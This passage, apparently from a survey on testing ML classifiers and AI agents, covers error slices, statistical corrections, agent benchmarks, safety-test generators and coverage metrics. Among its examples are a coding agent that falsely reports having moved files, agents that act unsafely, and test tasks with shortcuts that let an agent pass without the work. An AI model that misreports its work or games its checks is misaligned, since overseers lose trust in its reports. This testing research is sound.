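Only the last column counts clear errors by the classifier. These made up between 18% and 86% of the apparent failures. Most of the teddy-bear images were valid pictures, but nearly half of the valid ones no longer clearly showed a teddy bear.

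Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried to produce more valid images by moving the generator's internal code $w$ towards its average $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w).$$

Setting $\psi = 1$ leaves the code unchanged, and smaller values give more typical images. People accepted 44% of the handwritten digits at $\psi = 1$ and 80% at $\psi = 0.6$. Depending on the setting, they rejected 20–56% of the digits, 32–48% of small colour photos and up to 12% of clothing images. Each percentage is based on only 25 images, so small differences between settings mean little.

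The adjustment also made the accepted digits more alike, lowering a measure of their visual diversity from 0.194 to 0.152. This trade-off is awkward for edge-case testing because moving images towards the average removes the unusual ones.

### Finding weak subgroups

Testers can also look for patterns in a model's errors on existing examples. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task as finding subgroups, or "slices", that have a clearly higher error rate than average and are coherent enough to interpret. Without the coherence requirement, a program could collect every example the model got wrong and report a subgroup with 0% accuracy.

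Suppose a classifier detects a disease from scans with 98% accuracy. One subtype of the disease makes up 1% of cases, and the classifier is right in only 60% of them. Its accuracy on all the other cases is then

$$\frac{0.98 - 0.01 \times 0.60}{0.99} \approx 98.4\%.$$

Classifying every example of the subtype correctly would raise overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, so developers who track only overall accuracy could easily miss the problem.

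If a subtype makes up 1% of scans, a test set of 1,000 contains about ten examples of it. If the classifier gets six of them right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on the subtype runs from 26% to 88%. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five percentage points would take about 370 scans of the subtype, or 37,000 randomly chosen scans. Testers can much more easily collect extra scans of the subtype and give them a combined weight of 1% in the overall result, as in importance sampling, but only if they already suspect that the subtype is a problem.

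The image classifiers in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) had an average accuracy of 76.3%, but their accuracy in the worst group was only 57.3%.

*VISLIX* (2025) describes two ways to search for unknown subgroups on which a model performs poorly. If the data include properties such as time of day or camera type, a program can calculate the error rate for many combinations of them. Otherwise, a neural network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The program clusters the embeddings and looks for clusters with many errors. Someone has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common, such as poor lighting, though captioning models can help.

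Researchers test methods for finding weak groups on data in which they already know those groups. *CB-SLICE* (2026) takes the ten examples that most clearly belong to a discovered group and counts how many come from the known group. A method can score ten out of ten and still miss most of the known group, so *CB-SLICE* also measures how much of that group the method recovered.

### When the weak subgroup is a coincidence

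A search through many subgroups will find some that look weak by chance. With 32 yes-or-no properties, there are 496 possible pairs. Suppose each pair picks out ten test examples, and the classifier is really 98% accurate on all of them. The probability of at least two errors in ten is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} - 10 \times 0.02 \times 0.98^{9} \approx 1.6\%.$$

The tester should therefore expect about eight pairs with an apparent accuracy of 80% or less, although none of them is a real weakness.

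Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, present a procedure called Janus that is meant to filter out such findings. It splits the test examples into two sets. In the first, it compares the error rates of examples with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes-or-no values at random to create decoys, which have the same group sizes but no real connection with the errors. If $R$ of the $L$ real properties and $D$ of the $K$ decoys show a difference above some threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

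$$\frac{(L/K)\,D}{\max(1, R)}.$$

Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 12 of 200 decoys pass. Chance alone would then account for about $10/200 \times 12 = 0.6$ of the six findings, or 10%. Janus picks the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It reports a property only if the second set of examples shows a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction.

Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions that required Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to look up codes in linked tables. The model got 65% of the questions with a long chain of lookups wrong, and 7.5% of those with a short one. Janus confirmed six properties, but five of them involved long chains, so those five probably describe the same weakness. It confirmed no properties on samples from two public benchmarks.

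The decoys offered no clear advantage over the older Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tested properties grows. When the researchers shuffled the errors to remove any real pattern, Janus still reported at least one pattern in 2.6–8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4–1.6% for the older method.

Requiring stronger evidence makes both methods report fewer false patterns but miss more real ones. In simulations with similar sample sizes, Janus found a real difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for Janus to find it 80% of the time, even though the property applied to half of the examples. A subtype making up 1% of cases would have one or two examples among 160, too few for any such test.

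### Checking the predictions inside a planning agent

Some reinforcement learning agents make thousands of predictions before each action, and testers can check each one as they would a classifier's answer. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) adapted CheckList to an agent that plays Tug-of-War, a strategy game built on the StarCraft II engine. Two players defend bases in an upper and a lower lane. Every 30 seconds, they can buy buildings that produce troops. The agent uses a learned model of the game to predict the results of possible purchases two rounds ahead, then estimates its chance of winning from each predicted state.

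Lam and colleagues tested the agent's model of the game against written rules of three kinds:

- Static state rules apply to a single predicted state. For example, a player cannot have troops of a certain type without a building that produces them.
- Transition rules compare the states before and after a move. For example, the health of a base can never increase.
- Symmetry rules resemble CheckList's invariance tests. If the tester swaps the upper and lower lanes, the predicted chances of winning in each lane should swap too.

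A program stores all the predictions in a database and searches it for violations.

The agent won 80–90% of its games against other types of agent. Lam and colleagues examined a game it lost, which included 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, the enemy's upper base gained health. In 663 predicted states, the agent had a unit called an immortal but no building that could produce one. Of these, 611 came from its last decision in the game.

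The violations show that the agent had not learned some basic rules of the game, but they do not show that this made it lose. Lam and colleagues did not compare the game with one the agent won, and a wrong prediction matters only if it changes what the agent buys. In one of their examples, a base's health rises from 1,991 to 1,994 out of 2,000, which is unlikely to affect a decision.

They also asked seven graduate students to write their own rules in a two-hour session that included a half-hour tutorial. The students wrote 126 rules. The researchers judged that 98 always hold in the game, 12 usually hold and 16 are wrong. A tester who used all of them would count some of the agent's correct predictions as errors.

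The method works only if people can understand the states the agent uses to plan. MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind, plans with learned lists of numbers, and nobody can yet reliably tell which of those numbers, if any, represent something like the health of a base.

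## Testing language agents that use tools

Unlike MuZero, a language agent leaves a record that people can read, called a trace, of its messages, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. Testers can therefore check the agent's steps as well as the outcome.

The configuration now has four parts: the user's request, the database contents, the tools' responses, and a policy document with the rules the agent must follow. A small change to any of them can reverse the correct action. For example, an airline agent may have to cancel a ticket bought this morning but refuse to cancel the same ticket if it was bought last week.

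Success depends on both the final state of the database and the steps the agent took to reach it. τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service tasks, scores an episode mainly by the final state. *AgenTest* (2026) points out that this misses some violations. For example, an agent that changes a booking before the customer confirms leaves the same record as one that waits. The AgenTest tool, which derives tests from a company's written rules, found 64 bugs in an airline agent and 89 in a retail agent, while the strongest competing tool found 20 and 41.

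### Two contacts with the same job title

Suppose a user tells an email agent to forward the third-quarter financial results to "the billing head". Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, describe how this can go wrong:

1. The agent searches the mailbox and finds the right email.
2. It searches the contacts for "billing head" and gets two results. One works for the company, and the other is an outside contractor.
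3. It sends the confidential file to the first result, which is the contractor.

Every tool worked as intended, and the agent looked up the recipient. A test that checks only for error messages, or for a contact search before the email, would pass this run. But the search returned two results, and the agent wrongly treated it as having identified the recipient.

If the employee comes first in the list, the same agent sends the file to the right person and passes a check of the final state. A tester can expose the fault by running the task with the results in both orders. This is an invariance test like those in CheckList, since swapping two search results shouldn't change who receives the file.

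The tester also has to decide in advance what counts as correct. Asking the user which contact they meant is clearly safe. Sending the file to the employee without asking may be acceptable, depending on the company. If the test doesn't specify this, two judges can reach opposite verdicts on the same run.

### Writing tests from a policy document

People who write test tasks tend to choose requests that the agent should simply carry out. In *EDGEGEN*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) examined ten human-written airline tasks and found that none required the agent to refuse compensation or check a customer's claim against the database.

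Their tool, EdgeGen, generates such cases from a list of tools, a policy document and a database:

1. A language model extracts rules from the policy document and keeps the five most important. Five rules have 32 possible combinations, including the empty one, which gives an ordinary task. Another model call removes combinations that contradict each other.
2. The program picks a combination for the request to challenge, and a workflow, which can be a single tool call, a chain of calls or a branching sequence.
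3. A language model with read-only access searches the database for records that fit the scenario. If it finds none, the program picks another combination and workflow.
4. A language model writes the customer's request and a list of checks in plain English.
5. The program verifies that the records exist and that the agent's tools allow the expected response. If not, it discards the task and starts again.

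In one generated task, a customer wants to cancel a return flight and asks for compensation. The database lists her as a regular member with an uninsured economy ticket that she bought long ago, and the airline has not cancelled the flight. To pass the checks, the agent must first identify her, then refuse both requests and give the right reasons. In another task, a customer falsely claims that a flight has already left. The agent fails if it acts on this claim without looking up the flight.

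The checks don't always match the rules. One booking task is supposed to test whether the agent gives the customer a booking reference and lists the baggage allowances. But its two checks cover only the choice of airports and the search for a connecting flight, so an agent that mentions neither the reference nor the baggage allowances would pass.

The extracted rules can be wrong too. One of them forbids more bags than the free allowance, although the airline's policy lets customers pay $50 for each extra bag. A check based on this rule would fail an agent that correctly sold a customer an extra bag. Abichandani and colleagues found few such errors when they compared the extracted rules with their own list. A more serious limit is that EdgeGen combined only five of the 40 airline rules it extracted, so most of the rules were never targeted by a test.

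### Training on the generated cases

Abichandani and colleagues also used the tasks for training. They generated 15 tasks for each of three domains and had GPT-5.4 attempt each task eight times. They kept the runs that satisfied every check and trained six smaller models to imitate them. Then they tested these models on human-written tasks: 10 for an airline, 10 for a shop, and 15 from ToolSandbox, where the agent manages reminders, messages and settings on a simulated device.

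The table shows the share of checks that the models satisfied, averaged over the six models and eight runs of each task.

| Source of the training tasks | Airline | ToolSandbox | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 57% | 58% | 66% |
| Human-written tasks | 58% | 68% | 67% |
| Tasks from a single prompt | 58% | 66% | 69% |
| TaskBench, an earlier generator | 58% | 65% | 69% |
| EdgeGen | 63% | 69% | 72% |

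Training on EdgeGen's tasks improved all six models in all three domains. The advantage over other training data was clearest in the airline domain, which has the most complicated rules. In ToolSandbox, human-written tasks worked almost as well. With only 10 to 15 test tasks per domain, differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

Training on more generated tasks didn't always help. In a separate airline experiment, one model satisfied 80% of the checks after training on 30 tasks but only 70% after 60. Adjusting the training settings raised this to 78%.

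Developers who can't retrain a model can still change its harness (the instructions, tool descriptions and code around it). Revising the harness with EdgeGen's tasks raised the score of Gemma-4-e4b, a small model, from 43% to 56% on the airline tests, while human-written tasks raised it to 51%. For GPT-5.4, the human-written tasks worked slightly better (83% versus 80%). As the number of generated tasks grew from 10 to 60, GPT-4o-mini's score on other generated tasks rose, but its score on human-written ones fell from 51% to 46%, a decline that developers would have missed if they had tested only on generated tasks.

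### An audit of passes and failures

GPT-4.1 judged all these runs, so Abichandani and colleagues checked a sample of its verdicts by hand.

| Finding | Airline | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Runs marked as successful | 10 | 10 |
| – confirmed as correct | 6 | 4 |
| – wrong or vague check | 2 | 2 |
| – mistake by the judge | 1 | 2 |
| – task left out necessary details | 1 | 2 |
| Runs marked as failed | 15 | 12 |
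| – real fault of the agent | 10 | 9 |
| – impossible or contradictory task | 4 | 2 |
| – invalid data | 1 | 0 |
| – mistake by the judge | 0 | 1 |

Only ten of the 20 successes held up. The agent didn't necessarily make a mistake in the other ten, because a vague check can leave the right outcome unclear. The sample is also small, so the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. But the result casts doubt on any pass rate that relies on these checks. The training examples had to pass the same kind of check, so some of them were probably flawed too.

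The failure verdicts were more reliable, with 19 of 27 confirmed. A developer can discard the eight false alarms after reading them, but nobody would normally read the false passes.

### What existing safety tests leave out

An agent can pass every test in a safety benchmark and still act dangerously in situations the benchmark omits. Chen and colleagues built SafeAudit to look for such situations. For a given set of tools, a language model lists 25 ways a sequence of tool calls could go wrong, such as an ambiguous search result or a value that has changed since the agent read it. It then writes 20 tests for each. Most of the simulated users are not malicious, though some press the agent to skip a confirmation.

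SafeAudit turns the existing benchmark into rules to find out which of these 500 tests add something new. A language model writes a rule beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT" for each benchmark case, and SafeAudit selects a small set of these rules that prevents the unsafe behaviour in the benchmark. It then gives the agent the selected rules and runs the new tests. The uncovered rate is the share of new tests on which the agent still acts unsafely.

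Chen and colleagues reduced the email part of Agent-SafetyBench, an existing benchmark, to 12 rules. With these rules, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini still acted unsafely in 56% of SafeAudit's email tests. When they asked a language model for possible failures without first listing sequences of calls, the figure was 32%. Across 12 environments from three benchmarks, SafeAudit's uncovered rate for this agent ranged from 13% to 78%. Newer models did better, and GPT-5 had rates between 7% and 13% in the five environments used to test it.

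The rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. It averaged 45% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Llama-3.1-8b. Llama's lower rate probably reflects weaker ability rather than greater safety. Given the same kind of rules, it completed 52–64% of harmless tasks, compared with 80–88% for GPT-4o-mini, and an agent that can't finish a task often can't finish the harmful version either.

SafeAudit may also miss intermittent failures because it tries the rules one at a time and drops a test as soon as one run looks safe. An agent that acts unsafely in 80% of runs, whatever rule it receives, would act unsafely in all 12 email runs with probability $0.8^{12}$, or about 7%, so SafeAudit would nearly always count this danger as covered. The uncovered rate also depends on the judge. For email, it was 46% with GPT-4.1 as the judge instead of 56%.

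### Turning bug reports into tests

*ABTest* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) started from 400 user reports of failures in three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In one report, a user asked Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The agent replied that it had already moved them, but a directory listing still showed nine items. Later it said it had lost the files and suggested looking in the Recycle Bin.

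From the reports, Dai and colleagues extracted 47 patterns of work, such as "change something, check the result, repair it", and 128 types of action, such as moving a file or undoing a change. They combined compatible patterns and actions into 647 tests in a real code repository. In one template, the agent is asked to run a command that creates two files and then undo the work. Possible variations include keeping one of the files or creating a conflict during the undo.

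Each of five combinations of agent and model went through the tests once, for a total of 3,235 runs. The automatic checks flagged 1,573 anomalies in these runs, and people confirmed 642 of them, or 41%. This percentage shows how often the flagged anomalies were real, but not how many failures the checks missed.

Claude Code had more confirmed anomalies with Claude 4.5 Haiku (119) than with the older Claude 3.5 Haiku (87), possibly because a more capable model gets further into a task and so has more opportunities to do something wrong. All the models were small or have since been superseded, so the counts are a poor guide to current agents. The method should stay useful for longer, because developers can rerun the tests on each new version and add new reports.

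### Does the same error happen again?

The explanation suggested by a failed run may apply only to that task. ProbeAgent, a tool by Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), tests whether it applies more widely. After a failure, a language model identifies the agent's error and its trigger, the condition under which the error occurred. ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks, which keep the trigger but change the subject, data or file format.

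Suppose an agent adds up figures from a spreadsheet but stops before saving the report. The proposed trigger is that the task requires the agent to save a file after the calculation. A sibling task with the same trigger might ask for a database query and a file in another format. Saving the wrong total, or trying to save the file and failing, would be a different error.

Huang and colleagues tested 119 explanations, 94 of them on at least three siblings. Among those 94, the error never recurred in 48 cases, recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings in 20, and recurred less often in the other 26. They counted only the 20 as general behaviours of the agent. A developer who acted on every explanation would have spent much of the effort on problems that may not exist outside one task.

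Three siblings can't settle the question, however. Suppose the agent makes an error in 20% of runs when the trigger is present, and ProbeAgent runs each of three siblings three times. A sibling counts if the error occurs in at least one of its runs. The error then has a 13% chance ($0.8^9$) of never recurring and a 48% chance of recurring in at least two siblings, so the same error could fall into any of the three groups.

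The siblings also all contain the trigger. If an agent often stops too early in all kinds of tasks, it will do so in the siblings too, and ProbeAgent will confirm the explanation that it stops early because the task requires saving a file. To find out whether the trigger matters, a tester would also need tasks that are as similar as possible but don't contain it.

Fair tests are also hard to generate. ProbeAgent's records cover 1,451 attempts to build a task. In 349 of them, the candidate failed an automatic check, which requires a reference solution to pass and doing nothing to fail. A language model then reviewed the rest and rejected another 638. In 565 attempts, it found shortcuts that would let an agent pass without doing the intended work. In 255, it found requirements that the instructions didn't mention, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail.

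### Scripted model replies

Most of these tests call a real language model at every step, which takes time and money, and the results can vary between runs. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, replace some of the model's replies with prepared ones from a stand-in called a mock. This is a structural test, which checks the parts inside a program and how they work together.

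Kohl and colleagues, at BMW and Amazon Web Services, give the example of an assistant for drivers. The mock greets the driver, calls the tools that look up the car and the customer, and reports that everything is fine. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres next Monday. The test then searches the trace for a call to the booking tool with the right appointment number and the reason "install winter tires". Testers don't have to judge the agent's wording, and they can translate the driver's messages and keep the same check. But the check can be too strict, since an agent that books the right appointment with the reason "winter tyre fitting" would presumably fail.

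Developers can test each tool alone, then the tools together with scripted replies, and then the whole agent with a real model, so that the quick tests run first. If a test fails at one level, they don't run the next level. Kohl and colleagues report that this made faults easier to locate, though they have not measured the benefit.

Scripting the model's reply removes the part of the agent most likely to make the mistake. In the billing example, a test with a mock that always picks the employee would pass every time. It would show only that the email tool sends a file to the address it receives, not how often a real model picks the contractor. A model update could change that frequency without changing the result of any scripted test.

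A mock model is more useful when the tester scripts it to make the mistake. For example, the tester can script a call that sends the file to the contractor and check whether the surrounding program blocks it. This tests the safeguard even if the real model makes the error so rarely that its probability is hard to estimate.

### Simulated customers

A customer-service test also needs a customer, and another language model usually plays that role. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people. Both groups dealt with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2, on the same 165 airline and retail tasks.

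The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and complain less than people did. Of people's messages, 29% were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o acting as the customer, and GPT-4o was polite about three times as often. An agent that can't cope with a vague or irritated customer may therefore still do well in simulation.

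When Zhou and colleagues told a user simulator to behave more like the people in their study, some features improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 71 to 65 on a 100-point scale. The agent succeeded less often with a few models trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people. They attributed this to the models' failure to follow the task instructions, so a lower success rate for the agent doesn't mean that a simulator is more realistic.

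They also compared the automatic verdicts, which are based on the final database, with participants' opinions. Participants considered 71% of the automatic failures successful, and a third of the automatic passes unsuccessful or only partly successful. With an automatic success rate of 63.6%, the two would disagree on nearly half of the conversations. The overall success rates would still be similar, at about 64% for the automatic check and 68% for participants, because most of the disagreements cancel out. A developer could therefore get a reasonable average from the automatic check but still investigate the wrong runs.

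Customers can also misjudge whether an agent handled a request correctly. Someone who receives a refund that the rules forbid may well call the conversation a success. The database check and the customer's opinion measure different things, so a tester needs to know which one a score represents.

Even with the same customer and judge, results vary from run to run. In the EdgeGen experiments, GPT-5.4 satisfied 71% of the airline checks on average, and 95% when only the best of eight runs for each task was counted. The higher figure measures what the agent can do at its best, so a customer who asks once should expect the average instead.

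### A 1% error rate over 50 steps

Suppose that an agent has to complete 50 steps, that it makes a mistake at each step with probability 1%, and that any mistake ruins the task. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of failure is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395,$$

or about 39%. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates, the agent is more likely to fail than succeed from 69 steps onwards.

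Agents that can recover from mistakes fail less often on long tasks than this formula predicts. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the failure rate over 50 steps drops to 22%. But mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites results for SWE-agent, a coding agent that used GPT-4. The agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of this gap may exist because an edit that fails once is probably harder than average.

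*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares the formula with results for ten models. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts $0.758^4$, or 33%, assuming independence, but the model completed only 22%. *Beyond pass@1* interprets such gaps as a sign that agents persist in their errors. However, the ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, well above the 34% predicted by the same calculation.

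Researchers have also disagreed about whether the risk of failure per step stays constant. Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), suggested that a constant risk could explain how success falls with task length. By 2026 he had concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that differences between tasks can produce the same pattern.

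For example, suppose half of all tasks have a 0.1% risk of failure per step and the other half 1.9%, for an average of 1%. After 50 steps, 33% of the runs have failed, compared with 39% if every task had a 1% risk. Most of the surviving runs are on low-risk tasks, so the average risk at the next step is only 0.6%, even though the risk within each task never changed.

A tester can separate the two explanations by running the same task many times and recording the step at which each run goes wrong. If the risk of going wrong still falls in later steps, differences in difficulty between tasks can't be the reason.

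## Measuring coverage and deciding when to stop

Every test campaign leaves almost all possible situations untested. Suppose a driving scenario has ten factors, such as the weather, the time of day and the speed of the car ahead, and each factor has five values. That gives $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, combinations. At 18 seconds per episode, running them all in CARLA would take five and a half years. A tester's claims about the combinations that never ran depend on assumptions, starting with how many factors it takes to cause a failure.

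### Covering every pair of values

Pairwise testing assumes that a combination of two particular values is usually enough to trigger a failure. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 combinations to cover. One test covers 45 of them, so the suite needs at least 25 tests.

Covering every pair of values across ten factors with five values each takes somewhat more than 25 tests. Any two factors have 25 pairs of values, so 25 tests would be enough only if no pair occurred twice. Each test would then share each of its ten values with four other tests, and no other test could share two of them. That would require 40 other tests, but there are only 24.

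If a pair of values, such as a low sun and a wet road, always makes the agent fail, at least one test in the suite will fail. This guarantee doesn't extend to failures that need three values. There are 15,000 combinations of three values, and a suite of 40 tests covers at most 4,800 of them. Covering them all takes at least 125 tests. Failures that need more than three values are even easier to miss. The BipedalWalker robot in the earlier example falls only when six places hold particular obstacles, and a pairwise suite of 50 tests would include such a course only about 1% of the time.

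The suite can also miss a pair that causes a crash in one run out of ten, because it may run that pair only once or twice. And it can't find failures that depend on a value between the five chosen ones or on a factor the tester left out.

### Coverage of visited states

The starting conditions of a test don't show which states a sequential agent reaches later. State coverage measures this by dividing the state space into cells and counting the ones the agent visits during testing. The policy for BipedalWalker receives 24 numbers, so dividing the range of each into ten intervals would give $10^{24}$ cells. Twelve hours of random testing produce at most about 130 million states, which can cover at most about $1.3 \times 10^{-16}$ of the cells. Most of the cells are physically impossible, but nobody knows how many are possible, so the fraction of possible cells covered can't be calculated.

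The 2025 survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* describes a way around this that resembles pairwise testing. The tester counts cells for pairs of state variables instead of all the variables together, which reduces BipedalWalker's total to 27,600. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead projects the states onto fewer dimensions and measures how much of the smaller space they occupy. Both approaches give usable percentages, but they also merge states that may differ in ways that matter.

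There is little evidence that visiting more states exposes more failures. SeqDivFuzz's search for unfamiliar states did worse than random testing in CARLA, and Mazouni and Gotlieb found that MDPFuzz usually did better without its novelty model.

### Neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a measure based on the inside of a neural network. Each neuron outputs a number for each input, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ in at least one test:

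$$NC(T) = \frac{\left|\{\,n : o_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\,\}\right|}{\text{number of neurons}}.$$

Neuron coverage is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute. Code coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because almost every input executes the same lines. Neuron coverage varies more. In three networks that read handwritten digits, a full test set of 10,000 images covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons. But for networks that detect malicious files, the test set for that task covered 100%, so neuron coverage can't guide further testing even if the networks still make mistakes.

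Some later measures dropped the threshold because it reduces a neuron's continuous output to on or off. Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how widely the outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that this creates new problems. For example, adding tests can lower the score. If two tests make a neuron output +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

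Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the score. The final score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 62.5 if the +5 and −5 tests run first and 100 if they run last. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

They also object to using coverage to measure how well a suite finds faults. A suite of only edge cases may expose many failures while covering little, and a suite of ordinary cases may do the reverse.

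For classifiers, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) tested directly whether image sets with higher coverage contain more faults. The researchers grouped similar misclassified images into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. They then drew 60 random sets of images at each of several sizes and compared sets of equal size, because adding images tends to raise both coverage and the number of faults.

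Across four networks and five sizes, the correlation between neuron coverage and faults ranged from −0.22 to 0.29, and only two of the 20 correlations were statistically significant. Geometric diversity, the volume spanned by the images' feature vectors, did better without using the network under test. Its correlations with faults were more consistent but still weak, ranging from 0.25 to 0.39.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed an earlier finding that coverage-guided searches uncover fewer defects than searches that follow the network's gradient towards a wrong answer. But retraining on the gradient-based examples did not repair the defects found by the coverage-guided searches, so the two approaches seem to find different failures.

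The results for reinforcement learning are no better. In *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020) compared two agents in Mountain Car. One activated 95% of its neurons during training and reached the goal in 42% of test episodes, while the other activated 86% and reached the goal in 77%. The correlation between coverage and reward was −0.06 for the first agent and −0.56 for the second.

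Testers look for low reward, so the −0.56 could even suggest that high coverage accompanies failure. It may also only reflect how both quantities changed as the agent learned. Tappler and Lorber (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, examined failures directly in an agent that plays *Super Mario Bros.* Choosing tests intelligently exposed more failures but did not necessarily raise neuron coverage.

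### Counting kinds of failure

Failure diversity measures how varied the discovered failures are, rather than which situations the tests have covered. Bartlett and colleagues record the agent's path in each failed episode, pad the paths with zeros to equal length, compress each one to a few numbers and group them with a standard clustering algorithm. They count each cluster as one kind of failure.

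The algorithm has to be told how many clusters to form. For each failure, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The silhouette score is the average of

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and a score near 1 means that the clusters are well separated. Bartlett and colleagues add a cluster only if this raises the score by at least 20%.

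Suppose the score is 0.50 with two clusters, 0.58 with three and 0.66 with four. Each step improves the score by less than 20%, so a program that adds one cluster at a time and stops when the improvement falls below 20% would report two kinds of failure. With a 10% threshold, it would report at least four. Two is also the smallest number of clusters for which the score is defined, which probably explains why so many of the counts by Kang and colleagues are exactly 2.0.

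The answer also depends on whether the tester clusters the configurations or the behaviour. The table shows how evenly the failures found by INDAGO and its successor INDAGO-Nexus were spread over the clusters, on a scale from 0 (all in one cluster) to 100 (perfectly even).

| | Parking: INDAGO | Parking: INDAGO-Nexus | Driving: INDAGO | Driving: INDAGO-Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of configurations | 0 | 64 | 62 | 57 |
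| Clusters of behaviours | 49 | 62 | 34 | 72 |

In Parking, INDAGO's failures typically came from a single kind of configuration but fell into five kinds of behaviour. In Driving, INDAGO-Nexus's failures were clearly more varied in behaviour than INDAGO's. They were slightly less varied in configuration, but that difference could be due to chance.

A cluster of failures is more useful if the failures have a common cause. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* checked this by retraining each of two image classifiers on its original training data and 85% of the images in one cluster of images it had misclassified. The retrained classifiers correctly labelled 67% and 69% of the remaining images in that cluster, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other clusters. The gap suggests that the clusters partly match real causes. Some of the improvement in the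 other clusters would probably follow any retraining, because borderline answers change from one training run to the next.

### Keeping the worst test for each behaviour

Quality-diversity search looks for varied failures from the start. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* applies a well-known version, MAP-Elites, as follows:

1. Describe the agent's behaviour in an episode with two numbers, and divide their ranges into a grid of 50 by 50 cells.
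2. Run some random configurations and store each in the cell that matches the behaviour it produced.
3. Pick a stored configuration, change it slightly and run the new version.
4. If its cell is empty, store it. If the cell is occupied, keep whichever configuration earned the agent less reward.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out, then use the oracle to find out which stored tests are failures.

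The researchers compared MAP-Elites with Novelty Search, which looks for new behaviour and ignores reward, and with MDPFuzz. Each method had 5,000 tests per task. The table shows the change in the number of failures relative to random testing.

| Task | Behaviour | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Position and vertical speed when the lander first touches the ground | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
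| BipedalWalker | Distance from the goal and angle of the body | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Taxi | Steps to pick up the passenger, steps to drop them off | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

More failures did not always mean more kinds of failure. In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites' failures filled 189% more cells than those from random testing, but in BipedalWalker and Taxi the number of cells filled did not differ significantly.

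Counting cells also favours MAP-Elites, because it is designed to fill them. The researchers therefore also measured how far apart the final states of the failed episodes were. By this measure, the Lunar Lander failures from the two quality-diversity methods were up to 30% less spread out than those from random testing. The researchers suggest that the lander first touched down in many different places but then slid into the same edge of the landscape. These count as many kinds of failure if an engineer wants to fix the landing, but as one kind if the engineer wants to fix the slide.

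The choice of which behaviour to measure also affects how many failures the search finds. Across four pairs of behaviour measurements for BipedalWalker, MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more failures than random testing. Novelty Search found anywhere from about 20% fewer to 90% more, so it's a risky choice for a tester who doesn't know in advance which behaviour matters.

### Estimating what remains unseen

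The kinds of behaviour that have appeared only once suggest how many have not yet appeared. Suppose 200 random tests have produced 10 behaviours that each occurred exactly once. By the Good–Turing rule, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the probability that the next test shows a new behaviour is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{10}{200} = 5\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of behaviours seen once and $n$ the number of tests.

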